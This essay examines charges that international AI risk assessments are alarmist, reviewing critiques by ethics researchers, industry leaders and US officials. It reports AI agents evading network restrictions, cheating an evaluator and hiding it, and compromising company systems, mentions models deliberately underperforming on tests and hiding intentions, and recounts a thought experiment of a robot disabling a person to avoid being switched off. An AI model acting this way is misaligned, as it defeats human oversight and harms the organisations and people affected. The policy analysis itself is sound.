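# Are international AI risk assessments alarmist? The sceptics' charges and the evidence

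## What are the international AI assessments and how are they written?

International AI risk assessments are scientific reports that governments or the United Nations commission to learn what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how far people can prevent it. Two groups produce them. One writes the International AI Safety Report and began work after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. At least four other members of the UN Panel have written for or advised the safety report,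 so agreement between the two groups is weaker corroboration than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### The reports in order

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, then commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul, and credits 75 experts with contributing. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on whole economies or societies). Later editions kept these categories.

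The first full report, which involved 96 experts, followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored well above earlier models on several hard benchmarks. Bengio (2025) therefore added a Chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report*, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. Because a yearly report dates quickly in this field, the team published two shorter Key Updates between editions in late 2025. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk.

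The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The UN Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report had to be ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its findings cover seven domains, including AI science, economic effects, human rights and child safety. The next annual report is due for a second Dialogue in May 2027.

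On 21 September 2026 the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief concerns a single incident, which took place between May and July 2026 during cybersecurity training and evaluation at OpenAI. AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves towards a goal) got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

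### Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and who can change it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets out most of the procedure. Under its rules, the Chair decides the report's scope, picks the writers and has the final say over content and wording. A secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) handles recruitment and paperwork and collates comments, with additional staff from Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded.

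A team of more than 30 people under two lead writers wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues say that outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they know. The team then sends a consolidated draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". Companies whose products the report assesses read the draft and commented on it, so the UK government's statement that neither industry nor government had any influence over the 2025 edition is true only in the sense that no reviewer could force a change.

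The Expert Advisory Panel has somewhat more standing than the other reviewers. Under the 2024 rules it meets at least twice for each report, and the Chair and secretariat try to reach a consensus among its members. If they fail, the Chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a section for such views, which includes a dissent from Ireland. These rules formally covered only the first report and its interim version. However, the UK government's landing page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025 while work on the second report was under way, still offers members the option of having a differing view noted.

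When the UK government announced the principles, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries for policymakers, as Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, but no government approves the text of the International AI Safety Report. For the dispute over alarmism, this means that a government cannot weaken a warning it dislikes, but also that the involvement of nominees from some 30 countries does not show that any of those countries has endorsed the report. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, or even of the Chair.

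Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the 2026 text, whereas the 2024 rules gave the final decision to the Chair alone. Both can be true if the Chair leaves most of the wording to the writers and decides only when they can't agree. Either way, the Chair and some 30 writers shape the report far more than the rest of the 100 experts do.

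### How the UN chose its Panel

The UN General Assembly founded the UN Panel in August 2025 with a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are not eligible, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, chosen for expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of region and gender. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.

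The UN Panel has a wider mandate than the safety report. It assesses the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of all non-military AI, while the safety report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks. In keeping with this wider mandate, the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* discusses medicine, schools and poor countries' access to computing power.

The Assembly specified almost nothing about the UN Panel's working methods. Oweke, who earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says this is because governments could not agree on anything more detailed. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves. Neither governments nor the UN can edit the findings. For the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims "broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse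 every point. Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke, and the September brief was published as an "advance unedited version", so its judgements deserve a little more caution.

### Evidence without recommendations

Neither body may tell governments what to do. The 2024 rules require the safety report to stay neutral on policy, and the UN resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, describing options can come close to recommending them. The 2026 safety report has a long chapter on ways of managing risk, and *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), says the report "recommends" layering several of them. The UN Panel's September brief likewise contains no recommendations, but it reviews how aviation, nuclear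 power and cybersecurity handle accidents and presents these practices as options.

Some critics accept that the reports contain no policy advice but still object to their emphasis, because a minister who reads forty pages on a danger and a list of available safeguards will draw a conclusion about policy even if the report doesn't state one.

### Four terms

An *existential risk* from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically worsens humanity's future. If AI systems took control of the world and people could never regain it, that would count even if nobody died.

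A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. The standard example is a small group that designs a pathogen with AI's help and uses it to start a pandemic. The UN Panel uses "catastrophic" more loosely in its July report. It warns of "catastrophic outcomes" if safeguards fall behind capabilities, and its examples of misuse range from biotechnology to fraud and financial manipulation.

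The meaning of *loss of control* has changed between documents. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio used it for future scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. The UN Panel's definition of September 2026, which its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* repeats, is easier to meet. It covers any case in which people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. An agent that copies itself to outside servers faster than its operators can delete the copies would meet this definition on the first day, but would meet the 2024 one only if society as a whole could not constrain it. This report uses the broader 2026 definition, under which a loss of control may be trivial, catastrophic or existential, depending on what the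 system does next.

*Present harms* are harms that AI already causes, for instance when someone uses it to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague. A harm can be both present and catastrophic, because "present" refers to timing and "catastrophic" to size. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, for example, and a large enough attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe. The 2026 safety report lists scams and non-consensual intimate images as emerging risks alongside biological weapons, so "emerging" does not mean "hypothetical" there.

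### The charges and how to test them

Critics of the assessments press three charges:

- The reports give speculative catastrophe more space and a more alarming tone than the evidence supports, at the expense of present harms.
- Their authors come from too narrow a circle, the AI safety community: researchers, institutes and funders whose main concern is severe risk from advanced AI, many of them with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.
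- By treating AI as powerful enough to endanger the world, the reports lend official credibility to the industry's hype.

Critics often accuse the assessments of both overstating catastrophic risks and going easy on AI companies. For example, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the September brief elevates "abstract risks" of lost control and treats what they regard as a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem.

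The simplest way to check the first charge is to count pages in the risk chapters. The charge would be stronger if most of them covered loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and weaker if most covered fraud, bias, unreliable products and job losses. But there is no agreed standard for how much space each risk should get. An unlikely disaster may deserve more pages than its probability alone would suggest, because so much is at stake. A team whose remit is frontier AI will also write more about frontier risks, in which case the critics' disagreement is with the remit.

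Wording can mislead even when the page counts look fair. A text is alarmist if it makes stronger claims than the cited studies support, if its summary omits doubts stated in the chapters, or if it presents one side's view as settled. Careful statements of uncertainty and a fair account of expert disagreement are evidence against the charge. The summaries matter most because many officials will read nothing else.

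The evidence on the charge about authorship is who the writers work for and who funds them. Because the Chair and the writers decide the final wording and reviewers do not, a sceptic on the writing team is stronger evidence against the charge than several among the reviewers. Affiliation is an imperfect guide to a writer's views and financial interests. A researcher at a safety institute may doubt the catastrophic scenarios, and a university professor may depend on grants from a safety funder.

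The assessments' sources are relevant to all three charges. The 2024 rules allow citing work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast for journals. The critics' case is stronger if the passages on catastrophe rest mainly on company announcements and papers from safety institutes, and weaker if independent researchers have found the same things. For its September brief, the UN Panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, but also an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and wider research.

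None of this can settle whether the reports help AI companies or distract from present harms, because those claims are about how the reports affect readers. Surveys and experiments can test them. Researchers can show some people warnings about catastrophe, then measure whether they care less about biased decisions or fraud, or think more highly of the companies, than people who saw no warning. Newspaper coverage and parliamentary debates are weaker evidence because many other things influence them. The evidence on whether the catastrophic risks are still "speculative" is what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

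## What do AI ethics researchers object to?

AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI already causes, who gains power from the technology and who answers for it when something goes wrong. Most of them take a *sociotechnical* view, treating an AI system as software together with the people and institutions that build, sell and use it. Their best-known attacks on existential-risk thinking are about companies, philosophers and donors, and two of them came out before the first international assessment, so their arguments may not all apply to the assessments. Three recent pieces do criticise an assessment by name, two of them the UN Panel's report of July 2026 and one the first full International AI Safety Report.

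### A definition without designers

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with three earlier definitions, two from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and one from the European Union's AI Act.

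| Definition | Who sets the objectives? | Did someone design the system? | What does the system do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | yes, "designed to operate" | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit"; no person mentioned | no mention | "infers" how to generate outputs |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit"; no person mentioned | yes, "designed to operate" | "infers" how to generate outputs |
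| UN Panel, 2026 | no mention of objectives | no mention | "perceive, learn and act" |

In the 2019 definition, people set the objectives and design the system. The UN Panel mentions neither role. It refers to people a few lines later, but only as the source of the "human cultural traces" (texts, images and code) from which models learn. Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's statement that AI learns from "experience represented by data". He says the data is a collective resource, and that many artists and writers are fighting over its use. Calling it the machine's experience suggests that the machine laboured its way to a conclusion.

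His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Countries without their own AI research will rely on the UN Panel's account, so whatever it leaves out is likely to go missing from their policies too.
2. The Panel describes AI as a "system from nowhere", which acts by itself and has no makers. (The phrase adapts the philosopher Donna Haraway's critique of the "view from nowhere".)
3. Without makers in the picture, behaviour that companies engineered looks spontaneous. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a habit of flattering users. In fact, he says, companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened the habit, and executives then released them.
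4. Officials who read this will ask what AI does and neglect what companies decide.

Salvaggio blames the influence of Yoshua Bengio, whose outlook he sees in the definition itself. Bengio's recent work on existential risk stresses AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. In Salvaggio's view, people who fear AI and people who promote it both believe it is powerful enough to deserve all the attention, a belief that suits the industry and works as free advertising.

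This last step is the weakest. The OECD removed "human-defined" in November 2023, more than two years before the UN appointed its Panel, and gave technical reasons. It explained at the time that developers program some objectives directly, but a system can also acquire objectives that nobody wrote down. ChatGPT, for example, gets its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human ratings of its answers. The OECD also removed the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls.

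Someone defending the link to existential risk could point out that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, wrote that explanation. But his reason is a good one whatever his other views, as sycophancy illustrates. Companies rewarded chatbots for answers that human raters preferred, and the raters tended to prefer agreement, so the chatbots learned to flatter people without any engineer telling them to. "Human-defined objectives" would be a poor description of that process, even though humans are responsible for every stage.

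The OECD did not intend its new definition to absolve those humans of responsibility. In its explanatory memorandum on the definition (OECD, 2024), it states that the setting of a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human", even if the objectives are implicit. The same sentence appears in the OECD's *What is AI?*. The definition deliberately leaves out liability, but the OECD adds that liability "ultimately rests with humans".

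A law can hold people responsible even if its definition of AI doesn't mention them. The EU's definition, like the UN Panel's, leaves out "human-defined", yet companies that provide high-risk AI systems in Europe will have to report serious incidents, as the Panel points out. The EU can assign duties in the rest of its law, whereas the Panel only describes, so its wording matters more. One sentence borrowed from the OECD's memorandum would have answered most of the complaint about the Panel's definition.

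### Are the designers missing from the rest of the UN report?

Salvaggio acknowledges that the Panel gets the point right once, on page 38: "The primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". That sentence concerns only what the Panel calls "architectures of influence", such as the systems that choose which posts people see, and he would like the Panel to apply it to the whole AI industry.

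The UN Panel makes similar points elsewhere in its report. It writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities, and that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, so assurance depends on their goodwill. On the same page as the line about sycophancy, it calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". It cites research in which training after the initial stage increased a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of prompts by as much as 27%. Salvaggio's claim that the people responsible for such harms are "effectively absent" is true of the definition but much too strong for the report as a whole.

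He has a better case in the passages on loss of control. The UN Panel readily mentions companies and their choices when it discusses persuasion, but when it discusses deception, it usually describes the systems as the ones acting. Models may "autonomously choose" to do badly on a test, for example, or may be "actively hiding" their intentions. Even the passage on sycophancy explains it by the chatbots' motive to prolong conversations and people's liking for agreement, and doesn't mention the firm that decided to train on those preferences.

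Whether such language is wrong depends partly on the facts. Salvaggio argues that models did not learn to lie, because developers' prompts left lying open as a way to reach an objective. This objection is fair for a laboratory test in which the experimenters built that option into the scenario. It doesn't fit the OpenAI incident in the UN Panel's September brief, in which the agents cheated without step-by-step direction from a human. OpenAI had still trained those agents and given them their access, and a company can be fully responsible for behaviour it did not ask for.

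Some of his smaller charges hold up and some don't:

- He says that the chapter on evidence leans on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) without acknowledging their limits. The UN Panel lists several in that very chapter: models may have memorised the answers, many tests have become too easy, and models may recognise that they are being tested. It says less about his deeper worry, that a high score mainly shows skill at taking tests.
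- He says that the definition hides how the models work. Elsewhere the Panel gives a full page to the subject. It explains that language models learn to predict the next piece of text, that this makes fluent sentences easier to produce than true ones, and that readers shouldn't mistake confidence for reliability. Few of the Panel's critics would quarrel with that page.
- He is right that the workers who label data and moderate content hardly appear. Annotation gets a mention in a list of supply-chain stages that need more research.

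The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, extends the objection from designers to their motives. It credits the expert report it criticises with linking AI companions to deaths, but complains that the experts then recommend age checks and legal incentives without naming profit as the cause. The UN Panel does describe one such companion as "engagement-driven", and it wants governments to deal with whatever makes disinformation profitable. But when it discusses the deaths, it doesn't say who earns money from that engagement.

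### Dobbe: safety belongs to the whole system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) is a reply to the first full International AI Safety Report, written a week after the report came out in January 2025. Its standpoint is system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards in complicated, software-heavy systems such as aircraft and power plants. Dobbe, who teaches at Delft University of Technology, relies mainly on the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers.

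Its central idea is that safety is a property of a whole system, which includes the software, the operators, the people it affects, the work instructions, the managers and the pressures on them. An engineer can test a component by itself for *reliability*, or whether it does its job consistently, but nobody can tell whether it is safe without knowing where it will be used and what will surround it.

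Dobbe gives two examples to illustrate the difference between reliability and safety. If someone wants to use a face-recognition system to persecute a minority, the system may be dangerous because it works almost perfectly, and making it more reliable would make it worse. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

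Dobbe then shows that the 2025 report uses the narrower idea. Its glossary defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a "system" as models plus other software, such as an interface or a content filter. This definition of a system excludes users and organisations, so measures that concern them (training requirements, working procedures, bans on certain uses) are easy to overlook. The report does recommend system safety approaches at the start of its chapter on risk management, but he notes that the executive summary leaves this out.

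Dobbe also objects to how the 2025 report treats responsibility. It describes malfunctions as a source of "unintended" harm, which can occur even when users mean well, and he asks whose intentions matter. Once developers know that their models make things up or treat groups unequally, they can foresee the harm, even if a customer could not have predicted it. If the discussion centres on users, they may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, people blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

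Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers start with a particular use and its dangers, then work down to safety requirements for each component. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so this process has no starting point. Software also lacks the physical limits that keep a bridge or an engine simple, and developers keep adding functions and patches until no one fully understands the result. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe considers large AI models the extreme case. Filters and extra training applied afterwards can make a model more reliable, but the 2025 report itself acknowledges that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. He therefore argues that a claim to have made such a model safe has no clear meaning.

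Asked whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe, Dobbe gives a qualified answer, "In some ways, yes". He advises that simpler, purpose-built software would be better for many safety-critical settings.

None of these objections is that the safety report exaggerates. Dobbe calls its main conclusions comprehensive and informative, and thinks its findings about weak safeguards should alarm policymakers. He objects that the report wrongly frames the problem as one that better models and filters might solve. If he is right, the 2025 report was too optimistic about technical solutions.

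The argument goes too far in one respect, because some properties of a model are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model will give anybody a working recipe for a pathogen, a government can object without first examining each hospital and school that uses it. This applies especially to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, since no organisation controls where they end up. Tests of the model alone can therefore show that it is too dangerous to release, though the argument is right that they can't show it is safe to use.

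Later reports have come closer to his position. The UN Panel writes that evaluators should examine the deployed system "including model, tools, environment and users, not the model alone". It also judges that task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes fields. It wants guardrails against the accidental clinical use of general chatbots, since about one conversation in four already touches on health. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, without mentioning its outputs. Their glossary also explains systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding accidents that arise from interactions between parts, people and surroundings. But they still define an AI system as models plus software.

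Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of that edition. One of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had earlier written a paper with him on hazard analysis for AI. It isn't clear from the acknowledgements which changes, if any, he prompted.

### Who chose the risks?

Dobbe also objects that the 2025 report presents its list of risks without discussing whether the list is complete or how the writers negotiated it. He asks what might be missing and how one would arrive at an inclusive list. This objection doesn't depend on system safety.

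The 2024 rules let the Chair decide the scope but give no criteria for doing so. Bengio and colleagues give somewhat more explanation for the 2026 edition, saying that they narrowed the scope to emerging risks "following extensive consultation" and citing the Bletchley Declaration's concern with dangers at the frontier. They don't say whom they consulted or what the alternatives were. They state in a footnote that the report no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright. These four subjects are central to AI ethics research.

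The safety report points to the UN Panel as a body that considers these broader concerns, but the Panel's treatment of them has also been criticised. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the UN report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to structural inequality and the scattered harms of existing systems. They observe that these priorities resemble the research interests of some prominent Panel members. They argue that readers can't tell whether the Panel judged these risks to be the most important or happened to contain people who study them, though they don't doubt the members' integrity. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

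Tucker and colleagues are right about the UN Panel's method. The Panel says only that it "focuses on some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and never explains how it ranked them. They also object that the Panel plays down disagreement, which its mandate is to document. This is truer of some subjects than others. The Panel reports economic forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude and explains why the forecasters disagree, but gives no comparable range of views on loss of control.

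The lack of an explanation does not prove that the choice was bad, and the Panel could publish its criteria and end up with the same list. But for now, neither body can refute the suspicion that its leaders' interests determined what was included, and publishing the criteria would take very little effort.

### The wider critique of existential-risk thinking

These pieces belong to a longer tradition. In his footnotes, Dobbe cites the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on the dangers of large language models, the sociologist Alex Hanna on Silicon Valley's faith in scale, and his own paper for the AI Now Institute, a New York research group where he once worked. All of them have since written about AI safety or the pursuit of ever more powerful AI, though their targets have mostly not been the international assessments.

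The earliest critique, and the closest in spirit to the assessments, is "AI safety on whose terms?", a July 2023 editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. They argued that technical work on safety is necessary but insufficient, because safety depends on how AI interacts with institutions and people's lives, and that technologists should not decide by themselves which risks count. They were writing about the field of AI safety, four months before the Bletchley summit, and did not dismiss severe risks. But the question of who decides which risks count also applies to both assessments, as the dispute over the choice of risks shows. Nelson later became a senior adviser to the 2026 safety report.

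Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle" appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, a month before the interim safety report. They argue that many AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, because of seven overlapping ideologies. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that its prejudices persist in the race for AGI. They add that AGI has no defined purpose, so engineers can't test it for safety as they would test an ordinary product, and that talk of "safe AGI" therefore helps companies avoid accountability.

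The paper's argument about testing is close to Dobbe's, applies to existing general-purpose models as well, and has the same strengths and limits. Its historical argument is about motives, and may help to explain why AGI attracts funding and why its builders so rarely ask whether anyone should build it. But the origin of a worry doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. Whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen is a matter for experiment, regardless of who first raised the danger or why. The historical argument also doesn't transfer easily to the safety report, which is about general-purpose AI that millions of people already use.

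In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna address existential-risk talk and industry promotion together. They see "AI" as mainly a marketing term. They argue that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, so predictions of a machine uprising and promises of an AI utopia rest on the same fantasy. In their view, both also distract from low-paid data workers, surveillance and poor automated services. Of the works discussed here, the book comes closest to a plain charge of alarmism, because it treats the existential danger as unreal.

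Its central inference is doubtful, though. Language models could do a great deal of damage even if they understood nothing. The UN Panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely, however one describes the process that found it. Doubts about machine understanding are a reason to avoid words like "lying", but they are much weaker evidence about what the machines can do.

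The AI Now Institute is more concerned with power than with whether machines can think. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* treats AGI as a story that companies use to attract money and political favours and to put off questions about how their products perform now. This is a criticism of the industry, and much of it is compatible with the international assessments. The UN Panel itself warns at length about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries.

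### Is AI safety the same thing as existential risk?

Several of these critics write as if "AI safety" meant preventing extinction. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested that assumption in "AI safety for everyone", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They systematically reviewed the research literature and found a large body of safety work on practical problems with current systems, such as how to make models withstand deliberately misleading inputs and how to explain the way models reach their outputs. They see this work as a continuation of ordinary engineering safety.

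The paper is a reply to both camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh agree with the critics that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers with other concerns, misleads the public about the field, and turns people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. But if most safety research is about practical problems, having "safety" in its title doesn't make an assessment a document about extinction. Dobbe could accept all this and keep his objection, because much of the research the paper describes is the technical, model-level work that he considers insufficient.

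The claim that fear of loss of control excuses companies is also open to dispute. A manufacturer that sells a machine it can't reliably stop is more blameworthy than one that sells a machine it can, so to warn that developers lack control is to criticise them. The UN Panel draws a similar conclusion when it says that liability rules must deal with AI agents that cause harm without an identifiable human in the loop. Readers may not take the warning that way, and it would help if the Panel named the developer in the same sentence as the system.

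Kasirzadeh, a member of the writing group for the 2026 safety report, has also questioned whether existential risk and present harms are separate subjects. Her 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Manipulation, insecurity and the loss of shared facts would then be early stages of an existential risk. If that is correct, an assessment that sets present harms aside to concentrate on frontier systems could underestimate the dangers it was commissioned to study.

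## What do industry leaders, accelerationists and the US government object to?

AI ethics researchers mostly want the assessments to hold AI companies to account. Another group of critics, made up of technology executives, investors and American officials, wants governments to leave those companies freer. Accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is good and that warnings of catastrophe cause harmful delay, belong to this group, though not everyone in it would accept the label. Its members make three claims, often in one breath:

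- The feared outcomes are not credible.
- Talk of them produces rules that slow progress or protect the largest companies from competition.
- International bodies have no business assessing or governing AI.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still want the UN to study AI. The table lists five prominent critics, what each stands to gain, and whom each was criticising.

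| Speaker | Position | Interest | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Turing Award winner; Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 | founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models | people who warn of extinction; heads of AI companies |
| Jensen Huang | chief executive of Nvidia | sells the chips that most AI companies use | AI researchers and executives who warn of doomsday |
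| Marc Andreessen | co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | invests in AI start-ups | advocates of AI regulation |
| David Sacks | venture capitalist; became White House AI adviser in January 2025 | served a president who wants light regulation | the AI company Anthropic; predictions of a sudden leap in AI |
| Michael Kratsios | director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | promotes exports of American AI | international governance of AI |

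The four men from industry do not mention either international assessment in the statements discussed here. AI companies reviewed and commented on drafts of the safety report. Only the US government has publicly opposed one of the two bodies by name.

A speaker's interests don't make his argument wrong. LeCun's claim that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence could be true even if his company profits from it. Interests matter more when a speaker asks people to take his word for something, because then his judgement is the only evidence. People who warn of catastrophe have interests too. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and it will raise money more easily if donors share his fears.

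### Is the danger real?

LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." The argument behind the phrase, which he has made in talks and articles over several years, goes roughly like this:

1. Language models learn to predict text. They have no proper model of the physical world and can't plan well.
2. Making them bigger won't fix this. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told an audience at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them.
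3. Human-level AI will therefore need new designs. It will arrive gradually, and engineers can build in safeguards as they go.
4. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and nobody has to build it into a machine.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the last step in *Scientific American* in 2019. Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that a machine doesn't need any such wish. He gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which can disable a person who might switch it off. If the robot is capable enough to see that it can't fetch coffee once it is off, he argued, it will disable the person. LeCun answered that one would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without adding safeguards.

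So the two men disagree mainly about whether engineers can specify safeguards that work, which they can't reliably do at present. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that scientists don't know how to design AI that will always follow instructions and never harm people (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). LeCun could accept this about today's systems, since he has argued that language models are impossible to control fully and offers that as a reason to build something else. He is optimistic about machines that don't exist yet, while the assessments cover the ones that companies are selling now.

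The claim that language models are a dead end has become less reassuring. LeCun concedes that they are already superhuman at translation and some coding. The UN Panel's July report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Even if LeCun is right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, that makes only some kinds of loss of control less likely, and criminals can misuse much weaker models.

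Huang's position sounds more extreme. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he responded to AI researchers who had said the technology could wipe out humanity within a few years. "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," he said of 2030. In July he had called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

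Huang's other remarks are milder. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he considers concerns about AI safety legitimate and wants companies to assign engineers to safety and verification. He also said that development should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier he had advised AI labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control. None of this conflicts with the international assessments, neither of which predicts that the world will end by 2030. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026) reports that some members of the UN Panel also dislike apocalyptic language.

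The figure of zero is still a problem because Huang gave no argument for it, and no evidence could ever raise a probability of exactly zero. It is reasonable to think that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, but even a small probability matters when the potential harm is so large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that killed all eight billion people would mean an expected toll of eight million deaths, far more than most governments' emergency plans cover. Bengio relied on this kind of reasoning when he told the Security Council that countries need to plan for such possibilities "even if their probability is small".

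But the same reply could be used to demand government action against any imagined catastrophe, however unlikely. Andreessen made a version of this objection in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He called the idea that AI will develop a mind of its own and decide to kill people a "superstitious handwave", and asked what testable hypothesis its supporters had, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

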